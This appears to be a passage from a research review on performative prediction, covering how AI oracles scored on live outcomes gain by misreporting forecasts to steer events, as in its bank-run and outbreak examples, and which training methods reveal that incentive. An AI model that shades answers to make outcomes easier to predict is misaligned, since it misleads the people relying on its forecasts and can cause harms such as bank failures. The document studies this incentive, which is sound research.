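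*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentive from intent. An incentive exists if the best available policy would gain or lose from controlling something, while intent depends on why the system chose its policy. For example, an oracle's forecast could bankrupt a company even if the oracle had simply extrapolated from the company's debts. The oracle would have had an incentive to cause the bankruptcy, but it would not have chosen the forecast for that reason.

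A predictor's incentives also depend on how it is trained. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar, et al., 2019) compares two ways of training a question-answering system. In ordinary supervised learning, developers grade the system against recorded answers that it had no part in producing, so the causal diagram has no arrow from its answer to the world. In the second case, developers grade an online stock forecaster against prices that formed after traders saw its forecasts, so the diagram includes that arrow. Even if two oracles had the same design and customers, only the one that learned from the results of its own published forecasts would have had a reason to influence prices.

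The same paper says that a system trained on recorded answers will still behave after deployment as if its answers had no effect, even when they do. Rubi and Johannes would dispute this, since an oracle that considers the effects of its answers would fit the old records just as well. The diagram shows that training did not reward the oracle for its influence, but it does not show that the oracle ignores that influence.

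### Testing whether a system adapts

Anyone who draws one of these diagrams has already assumed which nodes are decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find out by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

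Their main example is a mouse on an icy floor. It can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it heads left, the probability is 30%. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the ice will head left because it will usually slip to the right. That change in behaviour is evidence that the mouse was going right in order to get the cheese.

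Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where one draws its boundary. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reason similarly about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. On their definition, the training process is an agent, but the finished program generally isn't, because it no longer learns.

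Ryan Carey, one of the researchers behind the path rule, doubted that the definition gives a full procedure for identifying agents. Commenting on Kenton's forum summary of the paper (2022), Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy and suspected no answer is objectively right. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He contrasted both with "proper agents", such as humans, which can adapt to a new environment without anyone redesigning them. This distinction matters for oracles because one that adapts by itself could start using its influence after its developers had finished testing it.

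The experiment can also detect incentives that the path rule misses. Everitt and Carey's 2021 paper considers an algorithm that recommends posts and might push users towards extreme views because extreme users click more predictably. One proposed remedy is to reward the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. No path then runs through the user's changed opinions. But Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to past clicks, which already reflect how earlier recommendations changed people. If users reacted differently, the fitted model and the recommendations would also be different. An oracle could have the same hidden problem if its developers scored it with a model fitted to data from years when published forecasts had influenced events.

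### Four systems

Here are the results of both tests for four systems. The second column gives the path test. The third and fourth give the adaptation test, first for the finished system and then for the system together with whatever produced it.

| System | Path from output, through the world, to a reward? | Does the finished system adapt? | Does it adapt if its makers or training count as part of it? |
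|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | No | No | Yes, to stay useful to its buyers |
| Weather model trained on past records | No | No | Yes, to score well |
| Economist paid for accurate forecasts of bank runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program that searches ahead | Yes, through the board | Yes, if it has the new rules | Yes |

A thermometer can affect the temperature, because somebody who sees that the room is at 15 degrees may turn on the heating. But it has no reward, so it has no incentive to influence the temperature.

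The weather model is a harder case. If developers reversed its score so that the worst forecasts scored highest, training would produce a model that forecast badly. The model and its training together therefore meet the definition of an agent. But they adapt only to improve the score, and their forecasts can't affect the weather or the old records. Someone who analyzed only the forecasts and the weather, leaving out the score, would find no agent. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the analyst includes. So it is more useful to ask what a system is an agent *with respect to* than whether it is one.

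The economist passes both tests without retraining. If more depositors start reading her column, she can adjust the next morning and announce whichever forecast is now most likely to earn her bonus. An AI could do the same if it kept learning from live results or worked out how its readers would respond. A frozen AI previously trained on live results would be an intermediate case, since it might have learned to use its influence but wouldn't adjust if that influence changed.

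A chess program that searches ahead would choose different moves if given new rules for the knight, so it is an agent with respect to the board. It isn't an agent with respect to the person across the table, because its search covers only legal moves, not ways to distract that person. Karnofsky's list of tools included Rybka, a chess program that can display its preferred move to a human player. Such a program plans for the replies of an imaginary opponent, but not for how the person reading the screen will respond to its output.

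### Which oracles are agents

An oracle that developers train once on settled questions resembles the weather model. It may search extensively for an answer, but its training gives it no incentive to influence the events it forecasts. An oracle that developers reward according to what happens after it answers is in a position like the economist's if people act on its answers. How far the finished oracle uses that influence to improve its score depends on the training method. An oracle that compares possible answers by the results each would cause, and picks the one with the best expected score, is an agent with respect to those results, even if it only outputs a number.

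Karnofsky's planning tool is closer to the chess engine Rybka. It searches over actions for its users to take, so its answers can be dangerous to follow, as with the plan to end suffering by killing everyone. But it becomes an agent with respect to its users only if it also chooses what to show them based on how it will affect them.

### An oracle as part of an agent

People can build an agent from an oracle that is not itself an agent. Suppose an investment firm writes a short program that lists possible trades, asks an oracle for the expected profit on each and makes the most profitable trade. Together, the program and the oracle are an agent with respect to the market, even if the oracle's forecasts don't change. Bengio and colleagues rely on this distinction when they keep the predictor in their Scientist AI separate from the scaffold, the surrounding software that uses its predictions.

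An accurate predictor can also produce an agent's behaviour by forecasting it. Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3, a language model that learned only by predicting text, could imitate an agent. If such a model is predicting what a dishonest salesman would write next, the most accurate answer is a manipulative sales pitch, even though the model has no goal of making a sale.

An oracle used inside an agent can itself become an agent if developers keep scoring its predictions there. Kenton and colleagues analyse actor-critic, a standard design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each possible action would bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic's score is −(*R* − *Y*)², where *Y* is its prediction for the action taken and *R* is the reward that followed. Although the critic is scored on accuracy, it is an agent by their definition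 because it would learn to make different predictions if the actor's actions had different results. Its predictions also affect which action the actor takes, and therefore which rewards follow.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 3 and another gives either 0 or 10 with equal probability. An accurate critic values them at 3 and 5, so the actor takes the gamble. The critic's prediction is then off by 5 whatever the outcome, a squared error of 25. If the critic had valued the gamble at 2, the actor would have taken the certain 3 and the critic's error would have been zero. Standard training methods don't directly reward this undervaluation, because they correct the critic's prediction for the action taken and treat the choice of action as given. But if developers compared many critics and kept the one with the lowest error, they would favour a critic that undervalued the gamble.

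## Why accuracy scores reward predictable outcomes

A predictor scored on live events can raise its score by influencing them, and the scoring rule determines which direction of influence helps. Oesterheld and colleagues analyzed a predictor that knows the response function *f* and gives the performatively optimal answer, the one with the best expected score once its own effect is taken into account. Knowing *f* exactly is a strong assumption, so the results show how much a predictor could gain from its influence, but a real one might achieve only part of that gain.

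### Why the extreme honest answers score best

Suppose for now that the predictor gives only honest answers, meaning fixed points. Its expected penalty then comes entirely from the uncertainty of the outcome, not from misreporting. This penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) under the Brier score and the entropy H(*p*) under the logarithmic rule. Both are largest at 50%, so if several honest answers are available, the one furthest from 50% scores best.

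Under every proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of the true probability, meaning that its graph can only bend upwards. Suppose a forecaster reports a 70% chance of rain. The expected score is an average of two fixed numbers, the score if it rains and the score if it doesn't, weighted by the true chance of each. Plotted against the true chance of rain, this average is a straight line, and every other possible report has its own line. A rule is proper if, at every true chance, no line is higher than the one for the honest report. The honest forecaster's score therefore follows the upper edge of all the lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex. Oesterheld and colleagues take this fact from a 2007 theorem by Gneiting and Raftery, which covers any number of outcomes.

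On a convex curve, no point lies above the straight line joining a point on its left to a point on its right. So a fixed point between two others can't score better than both, and under a strictly proper rule it scores worse than at least one of them. In the bank-run example, where announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true, 60% can't score highest under such a rule. With three or more outcomes, the same is true of any fixed point that is a weighted average of other fixed points.

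Convexity alone doesn't determine which end scores better. The Brier and logarithmic rules treat an event and its absence alike, so the end further from 50% gets the better score. In Heitzig's startup example, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 tie with a Brier penalty of 0.09, and 0.8 is worse at 0.16. An asymmetric rule could instead give the highest fixed point the best score every time, however close it was to 50%. Better scores therefore correspond exactly to more predictable outcomes only under rules that treat both outcomes alike, as the most common ones do.

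### The bank run, step by step

Now let the newspaper's AI give any answer it likes, honest or not. The response function is the one from before:

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

If the AI announces a run with certainty, the real chance is 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1, which is 94.6%. The forecast costs nothing if the run happens and 1 if it doesn't, so the expected Brier penalty is 0.054. Here are the same calculations for other announcements, with the logarithmic penalty in bits:

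| Announced chance of a run | Real chance | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 | infinite |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 | 0.456 |
| 10% (honest) | 10% | 0.090 | 0.469 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0.240 | 0.971 |
| 90% (honest) | 90% | 0.090 | 0.469 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.060 | 0.364 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the AI does best by announcing that a run is certain. Its expected score is then 0.054, which is 40% lower than the 0.09 it would get from the best honest forecasts, such as 90%. Of the 0.054, 0.051 comes from the remaining uncertainty about the run and 0.003 from exaggerating its probability by 5.4 points. The 0.09 comes entirely from uncertainty. Overstating the danger alarms more depositors and makes the run easier to predict, while the penalty for exaggerating is very small.

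The logarithmic rule penalizes a confident mistake without limit, so the AI won't announce that a run is certain when the bank would still have a 5% chance of surviving. Its best answer is about 97.3%, which makes the real chance 93.7%. The expected penalty of 0.364 bits consists of 0.338 bits of entropy and 0.026 bits for the misreport. The announced odds of a run are 36 to 1, when the real odds are about 15 to 1, although the exaggeration is smaller in percentage points than under the Brier score. Someone deciding how much to pay for insurance against the bank surviving, such as a short seller, would be badly misled.

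Under both rules, an honest AI would be indifferent between answering 10% and 90%, because both answers carry the same penalty. An AI that may shade its answers does better with a high forecast that causes the bank run. The lowest penalties it can get from low forecasts are 0.078 under the Brier rule, by answering about 3%, and 0.435 bits under the logarithmic rule, by answering between 5% and 6%. A slightly different response function would have favoured low forecasts.

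### Small misreports are nearly free

The bank could be an unlucky choice of example, but Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem is general. The expected Brier penalty for announcing *p* is

*f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)) + (*p* − *f*(*p*))²

The left-hand term is the uncertainty of the outcome, and the right-hand term is the square of the misreport, which is zero at a fixed point. If the predictor moves its answer slightly away from the fixed point, the penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the move, while the uncertainty changes in proportion to the move itself. A small enough move in the right direction therefore nearly always improves the predictor's score.

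In the bank example, raising the forecast from 90% to 91% raises the real chance of a run to 90.6%. The penalty for uncertainty falls by about 0.005, while the new penalty for misreporting is about 0.000014, so the oracle gains about 350 times as much as it loses.

At a fixed point between 0 and 1, there are two exceptions where the predictor gains nothing from a small move. Either people don't react to the move, or the fixed point is exactly 50%, where the uncertainty curve is flat. In the outbreak example, the only fixed point is 50%, which is also the best-scoring answer.

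In 2022, Chan had already found the exception at 50% for events with two outcomes and two particular forms of influence. At every other probability strictly between 0 and 1, a forecaster can do better by reporting a slightly different probability from the honest one, however large the fine if an audit exposes the misreport. Oesterheld and colleagues extend the result to any number of outcomes and a much wider range of response functions. If a smooth response function is drawn at random from a broad class, the probability that any fixed point short of certainty is the best answer is zero.

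The restriction to answers short of certainty matters. If announcing a bank run with 100% confidence would make it inevitable, the announcement is honest and earns a perfect score, so the predictor would have no reason to lie.

### How far the best answer strays from the truth

Setting the slope of the Brier penalty to zero gives the size of the misreport at the best answer, as long as that answer is not 0% or 100%:

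*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × (*p* − 0.5)

Here *f*′(*p*), the slope of the response function, is the number of points the real chance moves when the announcement moves by one point. It measures the predictor's influence. The misreport equals this influence multiplied by the announcement's distance from 50%.

The formula also gives the direction of the misreport. If a higher forecast makes the event more likely, as in a bank run, the slope is positive and the predictor announces a number farther from 50% than the truth. If a higher forecast makes the event less likely, the slope is negative and the predictor announces a number closer to 50% than the truth. In a milder outbreak with *f*(*p*) = 0.3 − 0.2*p*, the honest answer is 25%, but the best-scoring answer is 28.6%, because a slightly exaggerated warning makes people more careful and lowers the real chance to 24.3%. Both kinds of misreport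 move the real chance away from 50%. The gain in the outbreak is very small, with the penalty falling from 0.1875 to 0.1857.

Since no announcement can be more than 50 points from 50%, the misreport for a two-outcome event can't exceed half the predictor's greatest influence. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the real chance by at most a fifth of a point, the best-scoring answer is at most 10 points from the truth. Under the logarithmic rule, the limit is about 22% of the influence, or 4.5 points in this case. In simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues found that misreports reach these limits when the influence is at most a half. Above that, the largest misreports shrink, because people follow the forecast so closely that most announcements nearly come true.

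This makes misreporting a poor measure of steering. Suppose people follow a forecast almost completely, with *f*(*p*) = 0.95*p* + 0.03. The only honest forecast is 60%, which has an expected penalty of 0.24. Announcing 100% raises the real chance to 98% and cuts the expected penalty to 0.02. That announcement is wrong by only two points, but it makes the event 38 points more likely than an honest forecast would. An auditor who compared the predictor's forecasts with how often the events happened would find an excellent record.

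Oesterheld and colleagues measure how far an answer is from the probability it produces, which is the misreport, and how far it is from the nearest fixed point, an answer that equals the probability it produces. When the influence is below one, there is only one fixed point, and the answer's distance from it is at most the misreport divided by one minus the influence. If the misreport is at most 10 percentage points, an influence of 0.2 limits that distance to 12.5 points. An influence of 0.95 raises the limit to 200 points, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can differ by at most 100 points. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, as the influence approaches one, the answer with the best expected score can be almost 100 points from the fixed point.

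### Scoring rules that make misreporting expensive

If the trouble is that small misreports are nearly free, a designer might look for a rule that charges more for them. Write *G*(*p*) for the score an honest forecaster expects when the true chance is *p*. For any smooth proper rule, the misreport at a best answer short of certainty is

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × *G*′(*p*) / *G*″(*p*)

The slope *G*′ measures how much the predictor gains by shifting the outcome, and the curvature *G*″ measures how much it loses by misreporting. A good rule keeps the slope small relative to the curvature. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, where *G* grows like *e*^(*Kp*) for some number *K*, so the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/*K* everywhere. For any known limit on the predictor's influence, the designer can make the misreport as small as desired by choosing a large enough *K*.

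The drawback is very uneven stakes. Suppose the influence is at most one and the designer wants no misreport above two percentage points, which requires *K* = 50. The penalty for a small error is then about 4,000 times as large when the true chance is 67% as when it is 50%. Between 10% and 90%, the factor has eighteen digits. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near a half. An AI trained on such a rule might learn to predict well only in the range where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that any rule that guarantees small misreports in a two-outcome problem, exponential or not, must have stakes that grow exponentially as the guarantee gets tighter.

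However uneven the stakes are allowed to be, the exponential rule only removes the incentive to lie. In the bank-run example with *K* = 50, the best answer is about 92.7% and the real chance of a run is 91.6%, so the newspaper prints a nearly accurate forecast and the bank probably fails. Reversing the rule, so that the heaviest stakes are at low probabilities, gives a best answer of about 8.9% and a real chance of 9.6%, so the bank probably survives. Whoever chooses between the two rules would therefore largely determine whether the bank fails, perhaps without realizing it.

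With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small misreports, however uneven its stakes. A forecast for a three-way election is a point in a triangle, with one corner for each candidate's certain victory. The honest score forms a bowl-shaped surface over the triangle, and contour lines join forecasts with the same honest score. To penalize every misreport heavily, the surface would have to curve sharply in every direction compared with its slope, which would require every contour to bend tightly. But every convex surface over the triangle has some contour that loops around a fair-sized circle, and part of that contour must be fairly straight. The proof then constructs a world in which shifting the forecast along this stretch pushes the election towards results with better scores, so the predictor loses little score by misreporting and gains more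 from the changed election.

How damaging this is depends on the size of the error that no rule can eliminate. The theorem shows that this error grows at least in proportion to the predictor's influence when that influence is small. But the constant in the proof is only about 0.013, so for a predictor with an influence of 0.1, the proof guarantees an error of at least roughly a tenth of a percentage point. The result rules out a perfect fix but leaves open how good an imperfect one could be.

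### Random worlds

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations to see how large the misreports would typically be under the Brier score. They randomly generated 1,000 response functions for events with five possible outcomes. Each function was a five-by-five table of probabilities, in which each column gave the chances of the five outcomes if the predictor announced one of them as certain. A mixed forecast produced the corresponding mixture of columns. For each table, a program searched for the best-scoring forecast and compared it with the real probabilities and with the fixed point. The search did not finish within two minutes for 52 tables, which left 948.

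On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.100 from the truth and 0.152 from the fixed point, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of five probabilities. Overstating one candidate's chances by seven points and understating another's by seven gives a distance of about 0.100. The distances from the truth varied widely. A quarter of the forecasts were within 0.042 of it, and another quarter were more than 0.138 away.

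Misreports tended to be larger when influence was greater, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.31. Their size was somewhat more strongly correlated, at 0.41, with how far the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes equal chances. This fits the formula for two outcomes, where the misreport is greatest for announcements far from 50%.

These figures are weak evidence of how inaccurate a real oracle would be. In the random tables, the forecast is the only thing that affects the event, and the reported trend lines imply an average influence of about 0.56. A published forecast of next month's rainfall or a company's quarterly sales would usually have far less influence. The simulated responses are also linear, so nearly every table has just one fixed point. This leaves out cases like the bank run, where the predictor can choose between honest answers with very different consequences.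 The simulations do show that misreports aren't confined to carefully chosen examples. Errors of several points are common when a predictor has substantial influence, uses it fully and is scored with the Brier score.

### Optimal and stable predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the idea of a performatively optimal prediction in machine learning in 2020, alongside performative stability. They studied models whose use changes the data, such as a bank's model of which borrowers will default. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible error on the data that result from using it. It is performatively stable if, on the data that result from using it, no other model would have had a lower error.

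An analyst can test a model for stability using only the data collected while it is in use, by training a new model on that data and checking whether the new one does better. Testing for optimality also requires knowing what the data would have looked like under every other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the evidence these models produce never contradicts them.

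In the bank-run example, all three honest answers are performatively stable, meaning that each is the best forecast for the outcomes it produces. If the newspaper keeps printing 60% about banks like this one and 60% of them suffer runs, it has no reason to change its forecast. The word "stable" is slightly misleading, because a forecaster who strays from such a forecast may not return to it. After a small nudge, the 60% forecast drifts away towards 10% or 90%.

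Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points when the scoring rule is strictly proper and the predictor can report any probability. This equivalence fails for many machine-learning models. A loan-default model that uses only income and age might be the best of its kind for the borrowers it attracts and still be wrong about most of them.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a new model can achieve lower error than the old one. It can fit the existing data better, which they call learning, or change the data to something easier to fit, which they call steering. Suppose the newspaper has been printing 90% and considers switching to 100%. If the chance of a run stayed at 90%, the switch would raise the expected Brier penalty from 0.09 to 0.10, a loss of 0.01 from learning. But the switch also raises the chance of a run, which lowers the penalty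 from 0.10 to 0.054. This gain of 0.046 from steering is larger than the loss from learning, so the switch improves the newspaper's expected score.

Machine-learning researchers have often treated the performative optimum as the goal because it has the lowest error by definition. That may be reasonable for a bank that only wants fewer bad loans. An oracle's users want to know what will happen, so they have more reason to prefer a stable prediction, which is at least accurate. But a stable prediction can still be harmful, since one of the stable predictions for the bank helps ruin it.

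Oesterheld and colleagues describe the same contrast as a game between the predictor and the world. If the predictor moves first and knows how the world will respond, it picks the performatively optimal answer. If both move at once, the predictor treats the world's move as given, and the fixed points are the only outcomes in which neither player would gain by changing its move. Some training procedures lead to the second kind of behaviour, at least under favourable conditions.

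### Beliefs that make themselves accurate

Philosophers have a version of this problem about belief. According to accuracy-first epistemology, the basic aim of belief is accuracy, and the rules of rational belief are good because they serve that aim. In 2013 Hilary Greaves asked whether, on this view, a rational person whose beliefs affect the facts would adopt a belief because doing so would make their beliefs more accurate.

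Her hardest case concerns Emily, who is walking through a garden and can plainly see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If Emily is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out to play, and if she is certain that there is not, all ten will come out. In general, if her degree of belief that there is a child in front of her is *x*, each of the ten comes out with chance 1 − 0.5*x*.

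Emily gets a better total Brier score over all eleven children by denying what she can see. If she believes there is a child on the grass, she incurs no penalty for that child, but her best prediction for each of the other ten is 50%, for a total penalty of 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If she convinces herself that the grass is empty, her penalty is 1 for that mistake and 0 for the other ten, whose arrival she can predict with certainty. Under the logarithmic rule, she can't gain by completely denying that the child is there, because certainty in a falsehood carries an infinite penalty. But she can still cut her total penalty from 10 bits to about 6 by lowering her belief in the visible child to around 6%.

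In Greaves's case, unlike the bank run, Emily accepts an error about one proposition to gain accuracy about ten others. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a single proposition is enough, since the newspaper's AI gains by misreporting the event it has made more predictable. In both cases, the most accurate choice creates a situation that a different choice would fit better. Emily's beliefs would be performatively optimal but not performatively stable, because once she has convinced herself that the grass is empty and the ten children are out, she can tell that beliefs including the visible child would fit the world better.

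Most people would call Emily irrational, which seems to count against the idea that accuracy is the aim of belief. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply that the case conflates two things that accuracy can be used to judge: the act of coming to hold a belief, which is good or bad according to what it causes, and the belief itself, which is good to the extent that it fits the world. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man takes margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in his shopping. But if the detective records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the record, and it would be absurd for the detective to correct it by putting butter in the basket instead.

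On their view, if Emily cared only about accuracy, her best option would be to deceive herself, but the resulting belief would still be irrational. A belief is no more rational for having caused the facts that make it true. They apply this even to God. If God believes there is light when there is none, the belief is mistaken at that moment, even if it then causes the light to appear.

This account of rational belief is persuasive, and it clearly describes what people want from an oracle, which is something like the detective's record. But an oracle's answer is also an act, because people read it and respond. An oracle could rationally believe that announcing 100% would make a run 94.6% likely, and then announce 100% to improve its score. Its beliefs would still be faultless under Konek and Levinstein's distinction.

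## Which training methods teach a predictor to use its influence

Training won't necessarily teach an oracle to announce 100%, even if that answer scores best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

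"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learning system's data caused by the system's own outputs. Its main example is a news site's recommender, which developers score on how well it predicts clicks. If some readers are easier to predict than others, the recommender could raise its score by driving the rest away. This incentive stays hidden, meaning the recommender doesn't pursue it, if it learns only from each click, because its training doesn't connect today's article with who comes back tomorrow. Even a recommender trained on next month's accuracy might not pursue the incentive, since it might never learn which articles drive people away.

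The bank-run calculations show only that an incentive is present. Whether it is also revealed depends on the training method.

### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two environments simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In one, the learner predicts two numbers at every step and is penalized by the squared error on each. Both numbers vary randomly around zero, so zero is the best forecast for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step.

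The second number has a variance of 1, so forecasting zero gives an average squared error of 1, while forecasting just over 0.5 gives about 1.25. Suppose the first number normally has a variance of 1 too. An accurate learner then has an average total error of 2 per step, but a learner that keeps overstating the second number has a total of only about 1.25, because the first number has become perfectly predictable.

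Ordinary gradient descent passed this test. After each step, it moves each prediction slightly towards the observed number. The benefit of an overstatement comes one step later and on the other prediction, so no update reinforces the overstatement.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The copies include the learned predictions. If a learner happens to overstate the second number, its first number is easy to predict, so it is more likely to be copied. Learners now often failed the test, although the score was the same as before. They failed more often when the population was large, which makes unusual learners more likely, and when the copying was frequent.

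The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past self. Cooperating loses half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. Always cooperating averages 0 points per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximise only its present reward, so it should defect. Plain learners defected, but population-based training often produced cooperators.

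Cooperation appeared even when copying happened after every round, so the explanation can't just be that copying depends on results over several rounds while each learner optimizes for only one. Krueger and colleagues suspected that a correlation was responsible. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to collect the extra point.

To check this, they tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, with no population and no copying. If the previous action were random, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a habitual cooperator mostly cooperates after having cooperated, which earns 0, so its estimate for cooperating stays high. In three of the five runs they illustrate, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Ten of the full set of 30 runs failed this way, with the estimated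 values of both actions stuck at about −0.07. Longer runs of 50,000 steps did not fix this.

The Q-learning result needed a contrived start, however. The experimenters gave the learner one false memory of a defection that went badly and started the first round as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, the learner always learned to defect. So the result shows that a learner can mistake a correlation for a benefit of its action, but is weak evidence that this happens often.

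### The simulated news site

A third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the page made readers more interested in its topic. They also visited more or less often, depending on how much they liked the article. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article each reader would choose.

Readers' interests and the mix of readers drifted by design, even without population-based training, so the experiment tested whether adding it would increase the drift. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of readers faster and changed their interests more. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left.

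The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Below that, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If that holds more widely, a developer who finds no steering in a weak predictor has learned little about whether its stronger successor will steer. The pattern also depended on the settings, and it held when the site started with a roughly even mix of readers and the mix changed faster than the readers' interests.

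They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner there gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage over its rivals. Context swapping reduced failures in the two small tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although learners in a population of ten still cooperated up to 20% of the time when copying happened at every step. It also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation.

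In the simulated news site, context swapping had no clear effect on the drift under population-based training, and it slowed learning when population-based training wasn't used. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit that setting, because the copies of the site grow apart and come to need different recommendations. An oracle's developers would have a similar difficulty if they rotated predictors between cities or groups of customers, since those would differ from the start. A forecast for one city might also affect another.

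These experiments are old and small, and their designers made the influence easy to find. They are best read as showing that two training methods with the same score can teach opposite behaviour.

### Learning from past records and live outcomes

When developers train a predictor on a fixed set of past events, its answers can't change the events it is scored on. The records may still contain the effects of other people's forecasts. A predictor trained on bank failures, for example, may learn that alarming forecasts in the news precede bank runs, and from this that forecasts can change events. But the training doesn't reward it for changing them.

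Online updating, in which the predictor learns from each new outcome after people have seen its forecast, is less straightforward. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which predictions influence the environment, the environment produces new data, and developers retrain the model on those data. This creates an incentive for the predictor to use its influence, because that influence can change its score. But ordinary gradient updates still treat each outcome as if the forecast had not affected it.

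Suppose the newspaper's AI moves its forecast a small step towards 100% after each bank run and towards 0% after each bank that survives. On average, a forecast of *p* moves in the direction of *f*(*p*) − *p*, so it drifts to about 10% or 90%, as it did when the newspaper kept publishing the probability that resulted from its previous forecast. It never settles at 100%, the forecast with the best Brier score, because the chance of a run is only 94.6% when the newspaper publishes 100%, so the updates pull the forecast back down.

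Gradient updates can therefore miss predictions that would score much better. In the earlier example where *f*(*p*) = 0.95*p* + 0.03, they lead to the honest answer of 60%, although announcing 100% would score far better. For the outbreak, they lead to 50%, where the outcome is hardest to predict. The starting point determines which fixed point the method reaches, so it may still determine whether a bank survives, but the method does not favour a fixed point because its outcome is easy to predict.

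Developers would remove this protection if they changed the updates to include the forecast's effect on the outcome. For instance, they could fit a model of how people respond to forecasts and adjust the forecast to reduce the total expected error. This is a reasonable way to look for a performatively optimal prediction, but it would teach the predictor to steer the outcome.

### Keeping the version with the best record

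Developers can reveal the incentive without changing the training updates, by choosing between versions of a predictor according to their accuracy in live use. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson (2024) writes that this kind of selection could lead a predictor to use its influence even if no gradient passes through the effects of its answers, and gives population-based training and economic competition as examples. Even if a company never selects on live accuracy, its customers may do so by moving to whichever forecaster has the best record.

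How reliably this selection works depends on the number of forecasts. Suppose one version announces 90% for banks like the one in the example and another announces 100%, and different newspapers print them. The expected penalties are 0.09 and 0.054, a difference of 0.036. Individual scores vary by chance far more than that, so the company would need about 340 forecasts from each version before the difference was twice its standard error. A small trial would mostly select for luck, but a company whose service answers thousands of questions a day could detect the difference quickly.

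Comparing versions on the same events removes the advantage of making an event easier for all of them to predict. Suppose the newspaper prints only the forecast of the version that says 100%, and the resulting run counts in every version's score. The published version would have an expected penalty of 0.054. Another version that foresaw the announcement and gave an unpublished forecast of 94.6% would have a lower expected penalty of 0.051.

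However, a rival that didn't foresee the announcement might have answered 10%, and its expected penalty would be 0.77. The published version would win by a large margin because it had caused something its rival didn't expect. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* calls the corresponding problem in Demski's story a "market for entropy". Someone who can change an outcome has a reason to bet on something unlikely and then make it happen. So selection by relative accuracy can favour predictors that cause surprising events over those that simplify the world.

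### Reinforcement learning on forecasting questions

Reinforcement learning makes a model's better-rewarded attempts at a task more likely. When the outcome being predicted is still open, this sounds more dangerous than gradient updates towards a known answer, because it can reward an answer for anything that improves the score, including influencing the outcome. Most developers who train language models to forecast use questions whose outcomes are already settled, so the model's answers can't influence them.

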